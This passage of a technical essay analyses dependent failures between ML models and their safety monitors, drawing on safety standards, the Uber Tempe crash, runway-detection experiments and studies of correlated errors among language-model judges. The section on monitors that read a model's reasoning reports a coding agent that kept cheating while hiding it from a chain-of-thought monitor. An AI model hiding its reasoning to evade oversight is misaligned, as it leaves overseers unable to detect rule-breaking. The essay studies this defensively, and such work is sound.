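The first three decisions replace the learned monitor with a rule that uses a laser. The new design needs its own analysis because it may have new shared causes of failure. For instance, if the engineers mount the laser behind the same windscreen as the camera, dirt on the glass could affect both.

The power supply stays shared because its failure leads to a safe response. An engineer might also accept a shared item if it very rarely fails or if another layer would catch the result. Bloomfield and colleagues allow such partial dependence, provided that the assessment of the whole system accounts for it. Assessors therefore may not multiply the two failure rates as if the failures were independent.

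The fourth step is the easiest to neglect and, with learned components, the most expensive. Morikawa and Matsubara explain that engineers can't trace the effects of retraining to particular parts of a network, so they have to validate the whole system again.

Retraining can also create a new dependence between the model and the monitor. Yang and Wang propose retraining the model on the errors that the monitor catches. This is a sensible use of the data, but it removes mainly errors that the monitor could already catch. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the monitor catches 70. Retraining eliminates 60 of those 70 and none of the other 30. The model now makes 40 errors. The monitor raises an alarm for only 10 of them and still misses the other 30, so its conditional miss rate has risen from 30% to 75%.

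A similar problem arises if engineers save money on labelling by using the monitor's laser to label the camera's training images. Objects that the laser misses go unlabelled, so the camera's network learns to ignore them.

### Moving the safety requirement to the monitor

Safety standards give manufacturers a practical reason to make the monitor independent. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, uses automotive levels (ASIL) from A to D, the strictest. A component with no safety level needs only ordinary quality management.

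A neural network that must prevent collisions would be assigned a high safety integrity level. Nobody knows how a network can meet that level, because the standards expect engineers to specify the software's behaviour and trace each requirement through the code. Morikawa and Matsubara describe the usual solution, which is to assign the level to a monitor instead and treat the network as unrelated to safety. IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between the two, so engineers must first analyse common-cause and cascading failures and remove their causes.

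The requirement now applies to the monitor and is no easier to meet. The monitor must prevent the collision by itself, whatever the network does, and the evidence that it can do so must meet the full standard. The distance rule is a plausible candidate, but the learned monitor in the example is not, because it is just as hard to verify as the detector. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of their monitors for this reason.

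ISO 26262 also lets engineers divide a requirement between sufficiently independent components. An ASIL D requirement can be split into B and B, C and A, or D and no ASIL. Yang and Wang suggest pairing a network that is hard to verify with a monitor at a lower level, such as ASIL B. But under the standard's divisions of an ASIL D requirement, if the monitor is ASIL B, the network must also meet ASIL B. If the network can't meet any level, the monitor needs ASIL D.

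Independence in these standards means engineering independence. An assessor can confirm that two components have separate sensors, processors and teams, but can't tell from this how often they will fail together.

### The standards in late 2026

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force. The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), and the vote on its hardware and software parts is due to close on 13 November 2026. Changes to the hardware part include new requirements on common-cause failures and diagnostic functions (IEC, 2026). Changes to the software part include new requirements on regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work, and a separate annex for the guidance on data-driven systems (IEC, 2026).

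The current edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, dates from 2018 and is also under revision. A draft of Part 8, dated 14 October 2026, is at the ballot stage. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements ISO 26262 for AI in road vehicles. According to Yang and Wang, manufacturers following ISO/PAS 8800 should manage the risks of unfamiliar inputs and keep monitoring the system in operation.

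ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The distance rule belongs to the second arrangement. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and does not impose requirements. ISO/IEC is preparing a technical specification with the same title, TS 22440, and closed the comment period on a draft of its third part in April 2026.

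In aviation, the main guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, the agency asks for systems that can monitor whether their inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits. As worded, these objectives would allow a monitor that shares the model's camera and training data. Another objective comes closer to independence. After defining the activities for all the other parts of the guidance, the applicant must decide whether the remaining risk calls for "an additional dedicated layer of protection", and provide one if it does.

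EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no person present. EASA has also separately proposed detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes this proposal as the first of two steps, with the second planned for 2026. An EASA (2026) paper for a September meeting outlines both the proposal and the draft Issue 03.

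### Independence against insight

The main objection to an independent monitor is that, without access to the model's internals, it can't predict the errors that this particular model makes. Yang and Wang concede that their monitor may miss a failure inside the network that leaves no trace in the signals it observes. The laser rule has a similar limit. It will stop the car before a wall, but it can't detect that the network has mistaken a red light for a green one.

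Monitors with more insight pay for it in dependence. One method trains a network to give a confidence value, c, with each prediction. During training, the engineers replace the prediction P with a mixture of P and the truth T:

*adjusted prediction = c × P + (1 − c) × T*

Suppose a pedestrian is present, but the network gives that a probability of only 20%. With c at 0.9, the adjusted prediction is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, which is still badly wrong. With c at 0.3, it is 0.76. The network can reduce its loss by giving a low c when it is likely to be wrong, and a penalty on low values stops it from giving a low c every time. The resulting signal reflects this network's weaknesses, but the network also produces it, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that such a signal is diverse enough to serve as the only monitor.

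Another method, attribution-based confidence, treats the model as a black box. The monitor makes altered copies of an input, changing mostly the features that influence the answer most, and counts how many copies get the same answer as the original. If 48 of 50 copies still produce "no pedestrian", the confidence is 96%. If only 30 do, it is 60%, and the monitor raises an alarm. The method keeps working when developers retrain the model. But as Bloomfield and colleagues note, the answers may be stable even for inputs unlike anything in the training data, so a network that always overlooks wheelchairs could get a high score.

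Designers don't have to choose a single point between independence and insight. They can use several layers with different degrees of dependence:

| Layer | What it shares with the model | What it can detect | After the model is retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rule with a laser | Little beyond the car and the weather | Solid objects in the path | Stays the same |
| Checks on brightness and blur | The camera | Poor images | Needs new limits if the model tolerates different images |
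| Attribution-based confidence | The camera and the model's answers | Answers that small changes overturn | Still works, but needs testing |
| Boxes around internal values | The camera, training data and internal layers | Unusual patterns inside the network | Needs new boxes |

The most independent layer should control the strongest fallback, so the laser rule can trigger full braking while the other layers can only slow the car. The dependent layers may add alarms but should never cancel one from the laser rule. The suppressed fuel alarm on the Airbus A340 shows the danger of allowing this.

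This answers the objection only where an independent measurement exists. In the red-light example, every layer that could help has to interpret an image, and most also depend on the model. The designer must then find another source of information (such as a radio signal from the traffic light), restrict where the car drives, or accept a miss rate and measure it carefully.

### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

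Language-model agents have the same problem in an extreme form. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor, usually another language model, can check it for signs that the agent is about to break a rule. In 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a monitor with access to a coding agent's reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only its actions. But when they penalised the agent in training for reasoning that the monitor flagged, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

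Such a monitor can run on separate hardware, come from a different company and use a different model, and still depend on what the monitored model writes. Monitorability is how much a reader can learn about a model's behaviour from what the model writes. OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in 2026.

An unchanged monitor can become less effective if the agent writes down less of its reasoning. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of violations when the agent writes out its reasoning in full and 20% when it writes little. If a new version of the agent writes little in 40% of the cases that matter, the monitor's overall catch rate falls from 90% to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%. A dependent-failure analysis should therefore list the written reasoning as a shared item and require the monitor to be retested with every version of the model.

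Claude Code's auto mode instead withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier, which protects the classifier from persuasion but also deprives it of evidence. A designer can have both advantages by letting a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning raise extra alarms while rules on the actions themselves remain in force. For example, the pharmacy's software can refuse to send an e-mail to an unlisted address, whatever the agent has written about it.

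### The separate brakes in the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report found that Uber's automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

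The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. A company other than Uber had designed these systems, with separate sensors and software, so they had much of the independence described above. Uber switched them off whenever its own system was driving. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and could interfere with them, and Volvo had not designed its brakes to select between commands from two systems.

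Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other 3. Volvo was testing its own product, but even a much weaker result would have favoured leaving the system on.

Uber's radars and Volvo's braking system shared a radio frequency, which a dependent-failure analysis should reveal. Uber dealt with the conflict by turning off Volvo's braking, the independent layer, when it could have separated the frequencies. After the crash, it moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

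### An independent fallback

With Volvo's automatic braking switched off, the fallback was the operator in the driver's seat. She was looking at her phone for much of the journey, and the Board named her inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The Board also discussed automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. A human fallback is therefore less independent of the model than it appears, because the model's good record makes the person less ready for its rare failures.

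Automatic fallbacks can have hidden dependencies too. He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* describes a drone that taxis along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the drone's distance from the centre line. The design has the same basic parts as Simplex and follows ASTM F3269, an aviation standard for runtime assurance under which engineers certify the monitor separately as conventional software.

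He and Schumann add a second neural network as an intermediate step. In simulation, one network was slightly biased on one side of the centre line, while the other did better there but made substantial errors far out on the opposite side. The monitor can switch to whichever network performs better at the time and use the safe fallback only if neither is good enough. This keeps the drone moving more often and works well for errors that only one network makes. But if both networks use the wing camera, a dirty lens would make both fail, along with any final fallback that steered by the same camera.

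The switch between components needs the same scrutiny. He and Schumann require that it avoid sudden changes that could damage the aircraft and repeated jumps between components. A fault in the switch can make a correct alarm useless, so the dependent-failure analysis must cover the whole path from the sensor to the brakes. In the car, that means checking that the monitor's command can reach the brakes even if the computer running the pedestrian detector has crashed.

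## Testing whether the monitor fails when the model does

A dependent-failure analysis can't show how often a model and its monitor fail together, so engineers have to measure it.

### The test procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Fix the model, the monitor and its threshold, run them on labelled data that neither has seen, and collect the cases the model gets wrong.
2. Measure the conditional miss rate, the share of those cases that the monitor accepts.
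3. Compare this rate with the one that independence predicts.
4. Inject faults that could affect both components, and measure the miss rate again for each fault.
5. Report the uncertainty in every rate, and repeat the test whenever the model, the monitor or the conditions of use change.

The first step, collecting the model's errors, takes the most work. Guerin and colleagues point out that this requires plenty of data from the setting where the system will operate. If a model errs on 1% of images, engineers need about 10,000 labelled images to find 100 errors. They can find errors faster by using artificially difficult images, but these errors may differ from the ones the model makes in ordinary use, so engineers should report the two groups separately.

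The prediction in the third step depends on what the engineers are testing:

| Component under test | What independence predicts |
|---|---|
| A second model that does the same task | It fails as often on the first model's errors as on all cases |
| A monitor with a known miss rate on staged hazards, such as foggy images | It misses the same share of the model's errors |
| Several monitors on one model | The share of errors that all of them miss is the product of their separate miss rates |

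Suppose a monitor missed 5% of staged hazards, but in a realistic test it accepts 20 of the model's 100 errors. If the monitor's failures were independent of the model's, it would accept about 5. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from 13% to 29%, which rules out 5%. If the monitor had accepted 2 of only 10 errors, the measured rate would still be 20%, but the interval would run from 2.5% to 56%, which is too wide to conclude much. Even a monitor that catches all 30 errors in a test might have a true miss rate as high as 9.5%.

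These intervals assume that the cases are unrelated, but thirty video frames of the same pedestrian are closer to one case than to thirty. Engineers can allow for this by resampling whole journeys instead of frames. They draw journeys at random, allowing repeats, until they have as many as in the original data, then recalculate the miss rate. They do this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

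The engineers should also compare how often the monitor rejects wrong outputs with how often it rejects correct ones. A monitor that rejected 30% of outputs at random would catch about 30% of the model's errors without being able to tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

The dependent-failure analysis supplies the list of faults for the fourth step. Schotschneider and colleagues survey monitors for several candidate faults, including fog, rain, adversarial inputs and silent data corruption, in which a hardware fault alters a network's internal values without causing a crash. Engineers have to introduce each fault at a point that the model and the monitor share. If they add noise only to the model's copy of a camera image, for example, the monitor gets a clean image that it would never get from a noisy camera.

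### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues published the data needed for most of this test in their 2026 experiment on runway detection. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted the model as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew a false box. A box was correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two boxes covered together, which is stricter than the usual 50%.

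The experiment combined three monitors. The rule-based ODD monitor used the aircraft's position, roll, pitch and yaw to check whether it was inside the approach cone. For instance, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway. In flight, these measurements would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors, not from the camera. The monitor could not check the weather because the dataset did not record it.

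The learned input monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges. It rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The third monitor applied box abstraction to the values in the detector's last internal layer. Dario and colleagues built its boxes only from correct detections.

The model was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, or about 447. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the published figures.

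| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Together the monitors roughly halved the residual hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105, but they also rejected 39% of the images the model got right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for a safety-critical system.

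They also describe the combined gains as close to the sum of the separate ones. The separate safety gains add up to 0.127, noticeably more than the 0.097 that the three achieved together. Independence is a better standard of comparison. Separately, the monitors missed 77.2%, 79.7% and 80.2% of the model's errors. If their misses were independent, the residual hazard with all three would be:

*0.202 × 0.772 × 0.797 × 0.802 ≈ 0.100*

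The same calculation works for each pair:

| Monitors | Residual hazard if misses are independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| ODD and input | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| ODD and internal | 0.125 | 0.127 |
| Input and internal | 0.129 | 0.131 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.105 |

All three monitors missed the same 52% of the 447 errors, about 12 images more than the 49% that would be expected if their misses were independent. The 95% interval for the observed rate runs from about 47% to 57%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The real interval is probably wider, because the test has about 28 images of each runway and they resemble one another.

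This is good evidence against strong dependence among the three monitors. If they had all missed the same errors, their joint miss rate would have been at least 77%. But it is weaker evidence that they work well together, because monitors that rejected images at random would also miss errors independently. The ODD and input monitors were not much better than random, catching 23% and 20% of the model's errors while rejecting 20% and 19% of its correct outputs. Only the internal monitor was clearly more likely to reject a wrong output than a correct one.

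### The same monitors on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then injected faults by applying five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three strengths, to imitate bad weather, poor light and camera defects. They left out the ODD monitor because the corruptions did not change the aircraft's recorded position. The table gives the results at the highest strength.

| Corruption | Images the model got wrong | Input monitor: errors caught / correct outputs rejected | Internal monitor: errors caught / correct outputs rejected |
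|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60.5% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |
| Defocus blur | 61.6% | 100% / 100% | 21% / 40% |
| Fog | 29.3% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Frosted blur | 40.7% | 70% / 73% | 20% / 18% |
| Gaussian (random) noise | 81.6% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

Under the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images. The internal monitor caught an error on only 4.7% of all images, so it missed 94% of the model's errors, compared with 80% on the original images. It was also much more likely to reject a correct output than a wrong one, so rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught more errors.

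Dario and colleagues attribute the internal monitor's weakness to its close connection with the model, because whatever disturbs the model also disturbs the values the monitor uses. A more specific cause may be that the monitor checks the internal values for each box the model draws, so it has nothing to check if noise makes the model miss the runway completely. The experiment did not test this explanation.

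The input monitor caught every error under the strongest noise because it rejected every image, including the 18.4% that the model got right. It also rejected every image for four other combinations of corruption and strength. This may be acceptable if the corruption is rare and the aircraft has another way to land. In that case the monitor is detecting that the camera is unusable, which a simple noise threshold might also do.

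In these tests, noise made the model err more often and made the internal monitor miss a larger share of the errors, so a test on clean images would have overstated the protection. The input monitor used the same noisy images and rejected them all, so sharing a camera did not by itself make a monitor fail with the model. An internal monitor also does not always get worse when the model does. In the strongest brightness test, its miss rate fell to 66%.

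The experiment also can't show how often the model and monitor would fail together in flight, because the researchers chose the corruptions and their strengths. They tested one small detector on synthetic images, with one monitor of each kind.

### How often language models give the same wrong answer

The monitor for a language model is often another language model. A model that evaluates another model's output, such as a guard model, is called a judge. Researchers have mostly used exam questions to measure how far language models share errors, because the correct answers are known and hundreds of models have already answered these questions.

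In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on the HuggingFace leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For every pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. This measure excludes questions that both got right, so two models do not appear similar merely because both are accurate.

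When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

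Kim and colleagues then estimated how much features of a pair of models added to this agreement. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace but 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. The researchers found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, although the "right" ratings there were one team's opinions.

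The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a conditional miss rate. Suppose a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, and it gets 20% of all questions wrong but 50% of the questions that the monitored model gets wrong. Out of 100 questions the model gets wrong, the judge also gets 50 wrong. If it chooses the same wrong answer as the model on 60% of those 50, it accepts 30 wrong answers. If its errors were unrelated to the model's, it would get only 20 of the 100 questions wrong and would match the model's answer by chance on about 7.

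Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that covers both parts of this problem. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, and they would choose the same wrong option in a third of that 4%. Chance agreement is therefore about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity score is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a choice between nearly tied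 options counts for less than a confident one.

Goel and colleagues measured similarity among 130 models, which they sorted into five bands by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band, so that two versions of one product would not inflate the result. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the increase, and the cause remains unclear.

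### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also affect how models judge each other. Kim and colleagues simulated judges that mark an answer as correct when it matches their own. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, and often overrated models from the same developer the most. They underrated more accurate models because they reject correct answers to questions they get wrong. In a monitor, overrating lets errors through and underrating causes false alarms.

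Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models to up to 8,707 questions, without a list of correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, as correct. It marked only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, although Llama-3.1-70B had scored higher than the small Qwen model on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

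The correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84 across the judges. Part of this is legitimate, because better models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They caution that this does not prove that similarity causes the bias. To prove it, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

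### Follow-ups in 2026

Models newer than those in the 2025 studies still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for judges, each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

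A correlation of 0.56 is large in practice. If two judges each err on 8% of pairs, the second would miss about 60% of the first's errors (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92), compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation *r* among *n* judges into an effective number of independent judges:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Three judges whose votes have a correlation of 0.56 provide as much statistical evidence as about 1.4 independent judges, since 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) is about 1.4. This figure doesn't measure how accurate their majority vote would be. If ten judges with correlated votes each judge 100 pairs, they provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent votes would, so treating their votes as independent understates the uncertainty. In up to 28% of the comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference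 between two systems, while a test that counted each pair once did not.

Other studies have found shared errors in different tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

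Some of these shared "errors" may come from the reference labels. If a label is wrong, or reflects an unwritten convention among human raters, every capable model may disagree with it in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, and lists shared training, unstated conventions and disagreement among raters as possible causes. Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of their reference labels, and the correlation among their ten main judges barely changed. A systematic bias in the labels could still distort that correlation. Engineers who test their own monitor this way should therefore have a person check a sample of the errors it shares with the model.

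### From exam questions to missed violations

A guard model has to decide whether a given output is acceptable, which may be easier than producing the output, just as checking that a list is in order is easier than sorting it. So even if two models make many of the same errors when answering exam questions, one could still catch the other's mistakes.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, directly tested how well models check answers, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured how much the share of correct answers rises when a system keeps only the answers the checking model accepts. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, it accepts 66 of every 100 answers, and 54 of those 66 are correct. That is 82%, a gain of 22 percentage points. If it accepts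 60% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 9 points.

The gain from checking was smaller when the two models tended to give similar answers, and smallest when models checked their own work, so the connection between similarity and missed errors also holds for checking. More capable models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, where a solution contains steps that a checker can test.

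Checking was much less effective with medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about these images and then check their answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. When the researchers swapped wrong answers among the models without naming the source, each model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a checker that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

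Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because the model repeated its original error in 79% of cases. In a narrower check, the model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then examined the image for that detail without knowing which answer it supported. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only hid the answer. The same model carried out every step, so changing what the monitor checks can help even without changing the model it uses.

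These two studies suggest that models which share errors on exams will also miss some of each other's errors as monitors. They do not show how often a guard model would miss a forbidden action by an agent. All the models in both studies were openly available and most were fairly small, and they checked answers rather than looking for leaked data or unauthorised payments. An agent may also break a rule it understands, in which case a shared gap in knowledge is not the problem.

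The same uncertainty applies to several safeguards around one model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) considers guard models, probes of the model's internal values and other defences against attempts to bypass its safety training. Even if these were built differently, they all protect the same model, so an unusual input that changes the model's behaviour could weaken several at once. The paper treats this as a hypothesis to test by measurement.

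### Whether another vendor's model is enough

A guard model from another vendor avoids one known problem, a model's tendency to accept its own mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that checking across model families worked better than checking within a family. But their families are not the same as vendors, since they count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, for example, as separate families although both come from the same developer.

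Among the most capable models, changing vendor seems to add little independence. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different vendors and 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in small models asked for rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, with no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

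These findings are compatible with Lu and colleagues' results, because avoiding self-checking is different from changing vendor. A second vendor's model may not share the first model's preference for its own answers, but it may have learned from much of the same public text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives overlapping training data, common base models and common tests as reasons to treat vendor labels as weak evidence of independence. It cites a study in which combining different models made the system more reliable, but by less than half as much as expected if the models failed independently.

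Two models may share fewer errors when they differ in capability than when they differ in vendor. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a leading model and a small open one had an average correlation of only 0.07. On RewardBench, the leading models erred on 11% of pairs on average, and the small ones on 34%. Those averages imply that a small model would miss about 43% of a leading model's errors, while a leading model from another vendor would miss about 48%. With only about 44 errors per leading model, this difference is too small to rely on. The difference in false alarms is clearer, because the small model would flag about 33% of the leading model's correct decisions, compared with 6% for the other leading model.

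How a model makes decisions can matter too. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested the hypothesis that an auditor from Google's Gemma family would share fewer errors with a Qwen judge than another Qwen model would, and found that it did not. The largest gain in accuracy, 10 percentage points, came from pairing a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict with a decisive one. The pairing with the most similar errors gained only 3 points. The comparison covered only six arrangements, which is too few to establish a rule, but it suggests what to test.

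The pharmacy can test whether two guard models miss the same disclosures by its own agent. Suppose staff collect 100 e-mails in which the agent disclosed something private and run guard models from two different vendors on them. Each guard misses 30. If their misses were independent, both guards would miss about 9 of the same e-mails, but staff find that both miss 22. The 95% interval for that figure runs from 14 to 31, so chance does not explain the difference. Adding the second guard still reduces missed disclosures from 30 to 22, but the pharmacy should not expect it to reduce them to 9. Staff would also have to count the legitimate e-mails that the second guard blocks and check the 22 shared misses for a pattern that a written rule could catch.
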